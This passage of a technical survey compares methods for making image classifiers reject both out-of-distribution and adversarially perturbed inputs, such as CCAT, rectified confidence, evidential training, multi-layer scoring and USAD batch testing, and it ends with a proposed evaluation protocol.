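Adversarial training with small perturbation budgets had little effect on the AUROC for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, but training with the largest ℓ∞ budget lowered it by 18 points. If resisting perturbations and recognizing unfamiliar inputs were a single ability, this training should have improved both.

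Part of the fall comes from lost accuracy. Detectors are worse at separating OOD inputs from ordinary images that the network misclassifies than from those it classifies correctly, by about 10 AUROC points on average. At the largest ℓ∞ budget, the network misclassified an extra 21% of ordinary images. With a 10-point gap, this would lower the AUROC by only about 2 points, so most of the 18-point fall must have another cause.

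Krumpl and colleagues note that adversarial training narrows the gap between the top category and the others in the network's raw outputs. If the network becomes less confident about ordinary photographs, the scores for those photographs overlap more with the scores for OOD inputs. Consistent with this, they also found that among the less accurate networks, most of them adversarially trained, OOD detection using confidence scores such as the top softmax probability fell steeply with accuracy. Detection using scores based on distances between hidden values fell only modestly.

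However, training that isn't aimed at robustness can do the same damage. A modern training recipe raised accuracy to 80.9%, but the resulting network had an AUROC of 0.74, the same as the network trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5. Many detectors seem to depend on features of ordinarily trained networks that other kinds of training can also disturb. The combination of training method and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 10% for the training method alone and 7% for the detector alone.

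### Why other studies found smaller effects or gains

An earlier comparison found that adversarial training had "minimal effects" on OOD detection at every level of difficulty tested. In *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2022) tested 484 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. For each classifier, they built OOD sets at eleven levels of difficulty, using categories from a larger version of ImageNet. A category counted as difficult if the classifier was, on average, very confident about its pictures.

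Both studies used the top softmax probability as one of their scores, so the choice of score is unlikely to explain the difference. The kind of adversarial training may matter more. Galil and colleagues cite ensemble adversarial training, which trains on images perturbed using other, fixed networks. This may change a network less than training against a strong PGD attack on the network itself. If so, their result would resemble the top rows of the table above, where small budgets had little effect.

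The two studies also found different relationships between accuracy and OOD detection. Across the 484 classifiers, detection rose with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.65 at the middle level of difficulty. Across the 56 ResNet-50 networks, the correlation was only 0.04, because detection improved with accuracy up to the level of ordinary training and then declined slightly. Galil and colleagues compared many designs and sizes, so their correlation may partly reflect other differences between old, small networks and new, large ones. A correlation with accuracy can even reverse from one design to another. Among vision transformers, a newer type of image network, the more accurate models were much better at ranking their right answers above their wrong ones (correlation 0.95), but in a related family called XCiT, the more accurate models were worse at it (−0.68).

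Adversarial training can also improve OOD detection. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) adds it to two networks trained on CIFAR-10. One represents each image as a point on a sphere, and the other also uses a second, differently curved space. An image's OOD score is its distance from a nearby training image in the learned representation. An optional step, sharpness-aware minimization, favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

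They made most of their training perturbations with Jitter, an attack that adds noise to its objective and shrinks the perturbation once it causes an error. The table gives the average AUROC over six OOD sets. For the last column, a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 altered both the ordinary and the OOD images.

| Network | Attack used in training | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
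| Sphere only | None | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Sphere only | Jitter | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Two spaces | None | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Two spaces | Jitter | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Two spaces, sharpness-aware | None | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Two spaces, sharpness-aware | Jitter | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Two spaces, sharpness-aware | Carlini-Wagner | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Two spaces, sharpness-aware | PGD | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Two spaces, sharpness-aware | FGSM | 0.52 | 0.85 |

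The same change in training raised AUROC on unaltered inputs by 6 points for the sphere-only network, which had more room to improve, and lowered it by 1 point for the two-space network. The choice of attack mattered far more. After training on FGSM images, the detector performed close to chance on unaltered inputs, although it did well when PGD had altered all the images. Li and colleagues attribute such failures to overfitting, in which the network learns to handle one kind of perturbation and little else.

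Li and colleagues' detector succeeds if it accepts an attacked photograph of a dog, because the picture still shows a familiar category, and rejects an attacked OOD image. High AUROCs in the last column therefore don't mean that the system rejects adversarial examples. Accepting the dog is useful if the classifier still predicts "dog", but if the attack has changed the prediction to "cat", accepting the picture lets the error through. The experiment shows that adversarial training can stabilize an OOD score, but not that it makes the score better at flagging attacks.

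### Do better detectors hold up better under attack?

Li and colleagues also tested twelve combinations of network and OOD score without adversarial training. Across their results, the rank correlation between AUROC without an attack and AUROC under PGD is about 0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from no relationship with only twelve cases. The Mahalanobis detector that Lee and colleagues proposed was the best without an attack, at 0.97, but fell to 0.74 under PGD. The sphere-only network with a Mahalanobis score was second worst without an attack, at 0.89, but third best under PGD, at 0.83.

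*RODEO* (2025) reports a more extreme case, from tests that treated one category of images as ordinary and all others as outliers. A detector called EXOE scored 86.5% without an attack and 0.3% with one, so detecting unfamiliar inputs well does not necessarily protect a detector against attacks.

The Bayesian networks that Feng and colleagues attacked fit the same pattern. On MNIST, the four methods were almost equally good at rejecting unaltered OOD inputs, but Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did much better than the others under attack.

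Calibration is also a poor guide to how well a classifier resists attack. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, usually did so and also helped networks rank their right answers above their wrong ones. The method divides all of a network's raw outputs by one positive number before the softmax. This changes the probabilities but not the order of the categories, so the network gives every input the same label as before. An attack that changed a label before the scaling still changes it afterwards. Uncertainty estimates on ordinary images can therefore improve without making the classifier any more resistant to attack.

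Krumpl and colleagues also improved calibration without improving OOD detection. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/255 cut the calibration error from 3.5% to 1.2%, but the AUROC for OOD inputs fell slightly, from 0.89 to 0.87.

Even without an attacker, a method that is good at detecting unfamiliar inputs can be poor at detecting errors. In tests by Krumpl and colleagues, GRAM, a score that measures how unusual the patterns in a network's hidden values are, had an average AUROC of about 0.90 for OOD inputs. At separating the network's wrong answers on ordinary images from its right ones, it scored 0.50, the same as guessing, while the top softmax probability scored 0.85. In tests by Galil and colleagues, Monte Carlo dropout was better than softmax confidence at detecting unfamiliar categories but worse at detecting the networks' errors on familiar ones.

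These findings make the co-variation test harder to interpret. Even without an attack, error detection can improve while detection of unfamiliar inputs gets worse, or the reverse, although many researchers treat both as uses of the same uncertainty estimate. If two abilities don't improve together, they aren't perfectly linked, but they may still share some causes.

### Training the uncertainty score itself

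Adversarial training usually targets the label. Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training*, targeted the disagreement score instead. They used ensembles of five networks with dropout and made ten passes through each, which gives 50 predictions per image. Their attack takes one step in the direction that lowers the disagreement U:

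$$x' = x - \varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x U(x)\big)$$

During training, they altered ordinary images in this way and added a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\beta\left(\frac{U(x')-U(x)}{\ln K}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\right)^2$$

Here K is the number of categories, β is 5 and ε_max is 0.02, or about 5/255. The penalty is zero when disagreement rises in proportion to the size of the change. For example, with ten categories and half the maximum budget, disagreement should rise by half of ln 10, or 1.15 nats, even though the attack optimizes the change to lower it. The method tries to train uncertainty to rise with distance from the data, which early researchers had hoped it would do by itself. It uses no OOD inputs.

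Everett and colleagues measured detection only at false rejection rates below 1%, because users tend to find more frequent false alarms unacceptable. They used the part of the AUROC that covers this range, rescaled so that 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect detection. A score of 0.75 means the rule detects about half of the OOD inputs on average across that range.

They compared three kinds of training: ordinary training, adversarial training with FGSM attacks on the label, and their own method. In each cell of the table, the first number is for unaltered OOD inputs and the second is for OOD inputs altered by the one-step attack on disagreement.

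| Training data | OOD inputs | Ordinary training | Trained on label attacks | Trained on uncertainty attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clothing | 0.62 → 0.50 | 0.65 → 0.50 | 0.92 → 0.91 |
| FashionMNIST | Digits | 0.97 → 0.69 | 0.99 → 0.64 | 1.00 → 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.75 → 0.57 | 0.67 → 0.50 | 0.68 → 0.84 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 → 0.51 | 0.71 → 0.50 | 0.97 → 0.95 |
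| 200 ImageNet categories | Other object images | 0.53 → 0.50 | 0.52 → 0.50 | 0.58 → 0.53 |
| 200 ImageNet categories | Random noise | 0.67 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.61 | 0.91 → 0.75 |

Training on label attacks had no consistent effect on the detection of unaltered OOD inputs. Across the ten dataset pairs that Everett and colleagues tested, it raised the score in five, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. It also gave almost no protection against the attack on disagreement. A network can therefore learn to keep its label stable without its uncertainty becoming more reliable.

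Training on uncertainty attacks improved the detection of unaltered OOD inputs in eight of the ten pairs. For CIFAR-10 with house numbers, the score fell from 0.75 to 0.68, and the rule caught roughly 36% of the house numbers instead of 50%. The training also reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 5% for CIFAR-10, 7% for ImageNet, and no more than 2% for the other datasets.

This is the best evidence that the two abilities can improve together, since training on slightly altered ordinary images made the ensembles better at recognizing entirely different ones. The evidence that the ensembles became robust is weaker. Everett and colleagues tested only the one-step attack used in training and left stronger versions to later work. For CIFAR-10, the attack was meant to lower disagreement but evidently failed, since house numbers became easier to detect after it, with the score rising from 0.68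 to 0.84. A many-step attack might succeed, as it did in the tests by Feng and colleagues.

Everett and colleagues also attacked only OOD inputs at test time, so their results don't show whether the ensembles would reject a dog altered to pass as a cat. Protection for one kind of input need not extend to the other. *HALO* (2025) illustrates this with a toy problem in which each input is a point on a plane. After ordinary training with examples of outliers, the network made no errors in classification or outlier detection on unaltered points, but small perturbations could push some points across both the boundary between categories and the boundary for rejection. Comparing this network with others trained on attacked ordinary points, attacked outliers, or both suggested that training needs to include both kinds of attacked points.

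## Can one system be built to reject both?

A system that rejects both kinds of input needs a score that is high for an out-of-distribution input such as a house number, high for an adversarial one such as a dog altered to pass as a cat, and low for an ordinary dog. The score must also stay high when an attacker tries to lower it. Standard adversarial training aims to keep the label correct and does not directly train the score. The designs below train the score, check it against a second one, or compute it from something other than the final output.

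### Training confidence to fall with distance

Ordinary adversarial training requires the network to label every image within the perturbation budget correctly and with full confidence. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, suspect that this requirement is why an attacker with a slightly larger budget or a different norm can often find a confident error just outside the region that training covered. High confidence can't sensibly continue in every direction, because images of other categories lie somewhere beyond the budget.

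Their method, CCAT, asks for less confidence the more an image has changed. For an image with label y and a perturbation δ, the training target is

$$\tilde y=\lambda(\delta)\,\text{onehot}(y)+\big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac1K,\qquad \lambda(\delta)=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty}{\varepsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

K is the number of categories, and onehot(y) gives the true category a probability of 1. The target for an unaltered image is its full label, while the target for an image changed by the whole budget ε is equal probabilities for all categories. The exponent ρ sets how fast confidence falls as the change grows. With ρ = 10 and ten categories, the target for the true category is 0.41 after a change of a tenth of the budget. After half the budget it is 0.101, just above the 0.1 of a random guess. Stutz and colleagues expect the network to keep giving near-equal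 probabilities to images changed by more than the budget, so that a confidence threshold can reject them.

Each training batch is half clean and half attacked. The attack searches for the change that gives any wrong category the highest probability, and an attacker would need the same kind of change to pass the threshold.

A small example shows why this can preserve accuracy. Suppose each input is a single number, with 30% of inputs at 0 in one category and the rest at ε in the other. An attacker with budget ε can move an input from either point to the other. Standard adversarial training then requires both labels at each point, so the best classifier assigns every input to the larger category and has an error rate of 30%. In CCAT, an input moved to the other point counts toward its original label only with weight λ(ε). The clean inputs determine the prediction at both points if λ(ε) is below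 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. CCAT's formula sets λ(ε) to 0, so the error rate is zero.

Stutz and colleagues trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations, then tested on larger ℓ∞ perturbations, perturbations in three other norms, altered frames around the image, and corrupted images. They also tested on distal adversarial examples, which start from noise instead of a photograph and so resemble perturbed OOD inputs. For each norm, they ran seven attacks with up to 50 restarts and 5,000 steps and counted the worst result for each image. The attacks were adaptive because they maximized confidence in a wrong answer. CCAT was more robust to attacks unseen in training than both standard adversarial training and the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues.

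### A second score to check the first

Confidence can fail completely in a network without such training. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues attacked a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with ten-step PGD, which cut its accuracy to 0.22%. They then rejected low-confidence answers, using a threshold meant to keep 95% of right answers. Accuracy on the accepted images was even lower, at 0.18%, because the rule rejected a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

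When they instead rejected images according to the probability of the true category, accuracy on the accepted images was 100%. A deployed system can't compute this "true confidence", because doing so requires the right answer, but it can learn an estimate. Let f_ŷ(x) be the ordinary confidence, meaning the probability of the predicted category ŷ. The rectified confidence is

$$R(x)=f_{\hat y}(x)\cdot A(x)$$

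where A(x) is a number between 0 and 1 from a small extra network that reads the classifier's hidden values. Training pushes R towards the true confidence f_y(x). The ideal A is therefore f_y/f_ŷ, which is 1 for a right answer and lower for a wrong one.

Confidence (the probability of the predicted class) and true confidence (the probability of the correct class) can together separate right answers from wrong ones where one score alone can't, because the class probabilities add up to 1. If the classifier gives an attacked image of a dog a probability of 0.8 for "cat", at most 0.2 is left for "dog". So among images with a confidence above 1/2, the true confidence is above 1/2 for every right answer and below 1/2 for every wrong one.

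This still works if A is slightly off. Suppose A is within ξ/2 of its ideal value, and the system first rejects every image whose confidence is at most 1/(2 − ξ). Writing f for the confidence, the remaining images satisfy

$$\text{right: } R\ge f\big(1-\tfrac{\xi}{2}\big)>\tfrac12,\qquad \text{wrong: } R\le f_y+\tfrac{\xi}{2}f\le 1-f\big(1-\tfrac{\xi}{2}\big)<\tfrac12$$

With ξ = 0.2, A may be off by 0.1 and the confidence must exceed 0.56. A second threshold at R = 1/2 then removes every error.

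The guarantee holds only for images where A is accurate, and an attacker will look for images where it isn't. Nobody can check A's accuracy on a new image without knowing the image's label. Pang and colleagues estimate that learning A to within ξ = 0.1 is like learning to classify 20 categories. Keeping A accurate for every image within the budget is like training a classifier with guaranteed robustness, which agrees with Tramèr's theorem that robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification.

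The table gives both designs' selective accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a threshold that keeps 95% of correct answers. The first three attacks are PGD with 100 steps and ten restarts. The fourth, a multi-target attack, targets the wrong classes in turn. None of the four is designed to raise the rectified score.

| Training | Score | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ∞, 16/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | Multi-target, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
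| Standard adversarial | Confidence | 86.5% | 57.3% | 34.8% | 69.1% | Not reported |
| Standard adversarial | Rectified | 86.9% | 58.2% | 35.3% | 70.2% | 56.2% |
| CCAT | Confidence | 92.4% | 51.7% | 45.1% | 67.1% | 34.2% |
| CCAT | Rectified | 94.1% | 53.9% | 48.0% | 68.0% | 36.5% |

CCAT did better on clean images and at twice the usual training budget, as expected from its design. Against the multi-target attack, about two thirds of the answers it accepted were wrong. But selective accuracy doesn't measure how many attacked images a system accepted, so CCAT may have rejected most of them.

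Rectification added only about one point to standard adversarial training and about two to CCAT, so most of the protection in the table comes from the adversarial training.

In adaptive attacks run by Pang and colleagues with a budget of 8/255, five attack objectives and 500 steps, the rectified score still did better than the rules they compared it with. In another test, they found that the smallest ℓ2 change that fooled the classifier was 0.87, while the smallest that also passed the rectified score was 3.28. But they counted an image as passing only if it scored above the median training image. A threshold that strict would reject about half of ordinary images, so evading a usable one should take a smaller change.

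The unfamiliar inputs in these tests were corrupted CIFAR-10 images. On foggy images, for example, using the rectified score, CCAT had a selective accuracy of 77% and standard adversarial training had 63%. Corrupted images still belong to one of the CIFAR-10 classes, so the results don't show how either system would handle an image that doesn't, such as a house number.

### Training the evidence to stay the same

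CCAT teaches confidence to fall as an image changes. Evidential adversarial training, from Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, teaches the prediction and its uncertainty to stay where they were. As in AEGIS, the network outputs an amount of evidence e_c for each category. The method adds 1 to each amount and divides by the total to get probabilities:

$$\alpha_c=e_c+1,\qquad p_c=\frac{\alpha_c}{\sum_j\alpha_j}$$

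The rejection score is the entropy of these probabilities. Training minimizes

$$L_{\text{evidence}}(\alpha,y)+\beta\,D\big(\log\alpha,\ \log\alpha^{\text{adv}}\big)$$

The first term rewards evidence for the right category on clean images and penalizes misleading evidence. The second term measures how far an attack moves the logarithms of the α's. During training, PGD searches for the perturbation that moves these logarithms furthest, so the attack targets the amount of evidence as well as the label.

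Logarithms are convenient here because if no log α_c moves by more than r, no probability changes by more than a factor of e^{2r}, which is at most 22% for r = 0.1. The entropy then also changes little, and the system makes the same decision before and after the attack unless the image was already close to the threshold. An attack that changes a confident label has moved the evidence much further than this, so the bound is of little use for the errors that a rejection rule has to catch.

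Sournac and colleagues compared seven training methods on CIFAR-10 with the same network design and budget. The table shows three, including IKL-AT, a recent method that keeps the network's raw outputs stable under attack. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The AUROC here measures how well uncertainty separates wrong answers from right answers to the same kind of input.

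| Training | Clean: accuracy, AUROC | Attacked: accuracy, AUROC | Corrupted: accuracy, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 85.1%, 0.87 | 51.6%, 0.97 | 76.1%, 0.85 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0%, 0.81 | 56.2%, 0.93 | 76.7%, 0.79 |
| Evidential | 88.2%, 0.86 | 55.4%, 0.97 | 79.9%, 0.84 |

IKL-AT resisted more attacks than standard adversarial training but was worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Sournac and colleagues repeatedly found that robust accuracy can improve while uncertainty ranking gets worse. To keep selective accuracy at 95% under attack, three earlier methods could accept only 18% to 26% of the images.

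Their main measure is the share of all images that a system both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over every possible coverage. For evidential training it was 2.2% on clean images, 10.7% on attacked images and 4.6% on corrupted ones, compared with 2.8%, 12.3% and 5.6% for standard adversarial training. This advantage came from evidential training's higher accuracy, since standard adversarial training had a slightly higher AUROC in all three cases. Compared with IKL-AT, evidential training also ranked its answers better.

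An AUROC of 0.97 under attack is far above most results for uncertainty scores, probably in large part because of how AutoAttack works. AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails, as Pang and colleagues point out, so the correct answers in this test are for unaltered images and only the wrong ones are for altered images. PGD alters every image. For one version of the evidential network, the share of images accepted and wrong was 10.4% under AutoAttack and 13.1% under 100-step PGD, although PGD caused fewer errors. The PGD result corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.8. The two tests used slightly different scores, but on clean images the share differed only slightly, at 2.64% and 2.85%.

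None of these attacks was designed to lower the entropy. The results are therefore better evidence of how well the system keeps the label right than of how well it catches an attacker who knows the rejection rule.

### Reading several layers at once

*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) proposes one score for detecting OOD inputs, attacks and ordinary errors. It works on an already trained network and needs no examples of OOD inputs or attacks.

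The method first compresses the values that enter each chosen layer and groups them into clusters. From the training images, it learns how often each cluster goes with each category. For a new image, every layer thus gives its own estimate of the category. The method places these estimates side by side in a matrix G and compares it with P, the typical matrix for confident, correct images of the predicted category:

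$$s=\frac{\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}G_{ij}}{\lVert P\rVert\,\lVert G\rVert}$$

The score s is 1 when the two matrices have the same pattern, and the system rejects images with a low s. If an attacked image of a dog is classified as "cat", the last layer may look typical of a cat while earlier layers do not.

Capelli and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-100 and set one threshold for each score to accept 95% of the correctly classified ordinary images. The table gives rejection rates for the more accurate network, a vision transformer. Feature squeezing is an older method that compares the prediction for an image with the predictions for filtered copies. The attacks had a budget of 8/255, and the table includes only those that changed a correct prediction into a wrong one.

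| Input | Multi-layer score | Top softmax probability | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, misclassified | 45% | 43% | 25% |
| House numbers | 66% | 66% | 80% |
| Scenery | 60% | 51% | 49% |
| DeepFool | 77% | 70% | 57% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 70% | 70% | 84% |
| BIM | 49% | 31% | 63% |
| PGD | 47% | 29% | 52% |

The multi-layer score has no severe weakness, but it is far from reliable, since it rejected only about half of the successful PGD attacks and two-thirds of the house numbers. On the other network, an older design called VGG16, it rejected 27% of PGD attacks and 54% of house numbers. Feature squeezing did better against PGD on both networks, but it took roughly 180 to 290 times as long as the classifier, compared with about one to three times for the multi-layer score.

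The rule rejected about 10% of ordinary images, more than the 5% in the threshold suggests. The transformer classified 86.6% of ordinary images correctly, and the rule rejected 5% of those and 45% of the ones it misclassified. More than half of the rejections therefore prevented an error.

None of the four attacks used the score s. Because s is a smooth function of the hidden values, an attacker could add it to the PGD objective and follow the gradient. Until someone tries this, the attack results are best read as applying to an attacker who doesn't know about the rule.

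### Testing a whole batch

A detector can achieve much more if it judges many inputs together. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, compare a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones and test whether both come from the same distribution. They use two measures. The first compares how widely the hidden values spread within each set:

$$V=\mathbb E[k(z,z)]-\mathbb E[k(z,z')],\qquad \text{discrepancy}=(V_{\text{reference}}-V_{\text{batch}})^2$$

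where k measures the similarity between the hidden values z and z′ of two images. The second adds random noise to each image 200 times and compares how the hidden values vary in response.

USAD combines the two measures into one number. To set a threshold for it, USAD pools the reference images with the batch, then repeatedly shuffles them into two new groups and recalculates the number. It flags the batch if the real split gives a larger number than 95% of the shuffled splits. When all the images are clean, the real split is just another random split, so false alarms occur in at most about 5% of batches.

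USAD flagged every batch of ten CIFAR-10 images, all altered by PGD at 4/255, while an earlier batch test flagged 29%. An adaptive attack that also reduced the discrepancy lowered USAD's detection rate to 82% for batches of ten, but USAD still flagged 99.8% of batches of twenty. Zhou and colleagues also adapted the Carlini-Wagner attack to each detector. USAD then flagged 45% of batches of fifty, while a recent detector that judges single images caught none of the attacked images.

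Batches help because random variation averages out. If an attack shifts some measurement slightly in every image, averaging over m images preserves the shift but shrinks the noise in proportion to 1/√m, so a shift too small to notice in one image can be obvious in a batch of fifty.

The advantage disappears when few of the images are attacked. The table gives the share of batches that USAD flagged when PGD at 8/255 altered only some of the images.

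| Share of images attacked | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 89% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 32% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 9% | 11% |
| 1% | No attacked image | 6% | 7% |

At 1%, the rate is hardly above the 5% expected for clean batches. Larger batches eventually stop helping because the 100-image reference set has its own sampling noise.

Even a perfect batch test would determine only whether the source of the images has changed, while a rejection rule must decide what to do with each image. If USAD flags a batch of 50 that contains five attacked images, rejecting the batch also rejects 45 ordinary ones. An attacker who needs only one error can send one attacked image among hundreds of ordinary ones. Rejectron, which Goldwasser and colleagues proposed, also uses a whole batch but then picks out individual inputs to reject. Zhou and colleagues suggest ranking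 the images in a flagged batch by how much each contributes to the discrepancy, though their guarantee does not cover that ranking. They present USAD as a monitor that can slow down a suspicious source or trigger a more demanding check, not as a replacement for detectors that judge single images.

A batch test also responds to harmless changes. Zhou and colleagues tested theirs on CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of photographs in the same ten categories. The two measures, used separately, flagged 8% and 10% of these batches. When the thresholds were raised to flag only 1% of them, both measures still caught more than 99% of PGD batches. The test can therefore tolerate a small natural shift, but these results don't show whether it could distinguish a batch of house numbers from a batch of adversarial dog images.

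### What a rejection costs

Many robustness tests count an attacked image as a success if the system either classifies it correctly or rejects it. Chen and colleagues showed in 2023 that a system can then look robust by rejecting slightly perturbed inputs that it could have classified correctly. At the extreme, a rule that rejected every altered image would never accept an attacked one, but it would also reject a photograph after ordinary file compression.

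Suppose two systems each receive 100 slightly altered images of dogs. System A classifies 54 correctly, gets 6 wrong and rejects 40. System B classifies 10 correctly and rejects 90. If only errors count, B is better because it makes none. If each rejection counts as c errors, A's total is 6 + 40c and B's is 90c, so A is better whenever c is above 0.12, which could easily be the case in a hospital where doctors must read every rejected scan.

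The right penalty for rejecting an input also depends on how much the input was perturbed. A classifier that rejects an image of a dog after a barely measurable change has failed, but it is sensible to reject the image once it has nearly turned into a cat. Chen and colleagues therefore lower the penalty as the perturbation grows.

CCAT aims to give near-equal class probabilities to images perturbed by half the perturbation budget used in training, so if training succeeds, the system rejects them. A standard adversarially trained network tries to classify them instead, and in the test by Pang and colleagues it still classified 54% of images correctly after a ten-step PGD attack. CCAT therefore has the advantage if a test counts only accepted errors, but loses it to the other network if the test counts only correct answers. For this reason, Pang and colleagues argue that a rule should reject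 inputs the classifier will get wrong, whether or not someone has altered them.

### Uncertainty thresholds and learned deferral

An uncertainty threshold treats every rejection alike. If a rejection costs c and an error costs 1, the best rule for a well-calibrated classifier is to reject whenever its chance of error, 1 − p(x), exceeds c. When a rejected input goes to an expert, the expert's own mistakes matter too. Learned deferral uses records of past expert answers to estimate e(x), the expert's chance of error on this input, and defers when

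$$1-p(x)\;>\;e(x)+c$$

Suppose the classifier has a 15% chance of error on a picture of a blurred dog and on a picture of a rare breed. The expert errs on 20% of such blurred pictures and 1% of such rare-breed pictures, and consulting the expert adds a penalty of 0.05. A rule that defers whenever the classifier's chance of error exceeds 10% sends both pictures to the expert. Learned deferral compares the classifier's chance of error with the expert's plus the penalty. It keeps the blurred picture, since 0.15 is less than 0.20 + 0.05, and sends the rare breed to the expert, since 0.15 is more than 0.01 + 0.05.

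The extra information helps little against an attack that produces a high-confidence prediction. If an attacked dog gets a probability of 0.98 for "cat", the left side of the rule is 0.02. Even if the expert would certainly be right, the system doesn't defer, because this apparent risk is smaller than the cost of consulting the expert. Designers can instead train a separate network to decide from the image when to defer, but an attacker who knows that network can include it in the attack, much as Carlini and Wagner did when they treated rejection as an eleventh category.

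OOD inputs cause a different problem. The system learned e(x) from familiar cases, so its estimate for an image of a house number may be as unreliable as the classifier's confidence. The expert also needs the option of answering "none of these", because otherwise the expert will have to give the input a wrong label too.

Jung and Lau's full system gives some indication of what deferral can achieve under attack, although its experts are other networks. Under the targeted attack, the committee of sixteen alone classified about 18% of all images correctly and 52% incorrectly, and rejected the other 30%. When four more specialists handled the rejected images, correct answers rose to about 39% of all images and wrong ones stayed at about 50%. The specialists made these gains against a somewhat weaker attack, and they could not correct errors on images that the committee had not passed on.

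A person can still recognize a dog after a change within the usual budget, even one that may fool another network. Either rule benefits from this only if the image reaches the person. Deferral also lets an attacker flood the expert with cases or, if there are several experts, try to steer each case to the one least able to judge it.

### How to test such a system

The experiments in this field use different thresholds, inputs and attackers, which makes it hard to say whether any one system handles both kinds of input. A fair test would keep the system and its threshold fixed throughout:

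1. Set the threshold on held-out ordinary images, for example to reject 5% of them, without using OOD or attacked images. Then measure the false rejection rate on fresh ordinary images, and record how many of the rejected answers were right.
2. Measure the rejection rate on natural OOD inputs, both near and far.
3. Perturb the same OOD inputs to lower the uncertainty score, and measure the rate again.
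4. Attack ordinary images without regard to the score. Use both a strong many-step attack and one that stops near the boundary, because scores that catch one often miss the other.
5. Attack ordinary images with the score as part of the objective. Try several objectives and restarts, including an attack that first causes the error and then lowers the score.
6. Repeat the attacks with smaller budgets, to see how many images the system rejects that it could have classified.

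For inputs with a correct label, each test should report three shares that add up to 100%: right answers accepted, wrong answers accepted, and rejections. Only the last two apply to OOD inputs. Readers can then decide how heavily to weigh rejections for their own use. An attacked image should count as a failure if any of the attacks gets a wrong answer accepted, since a real attacker can choose among them.

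The adaptive attack should also be tested with no limit on perturbation size. An attacker can then replace the dog with an ordinary photograph of a cat that the system accepts, so the success rate should approach 100%. If it doesn't, the attack is failing to find solutions that exist, and its results at 8/255 will make the system look safer than it is.

The next table compares the five designs with this protocol.

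| Design | How the threshold was set | Unfamiliar inputs | Perturbed OOD inputs | Attacks that ignore the score | Attacks aimed at the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT | Keeps 99% of right answers | Corrupted images | Optimized noise | Yes, by Pang and colleagues | Yes |
| Rectified confidence | Keeps 95% of right answers | Corrupted images | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evidential training | Averaged over all thresholds | Corrupted images | No | Yes | No |
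| Multi-layer score | Keeps 95% of right answers | House numbers, scenery, corrupted images | No | Yes | No |
| USAD | Flags about 5% of clean batches | New photographs of the same categories | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the multi-layer score was tested at a single threshold on both adversarial images and natural images from outside the classifier's categories, and none of the attacks was designed to evade the score.
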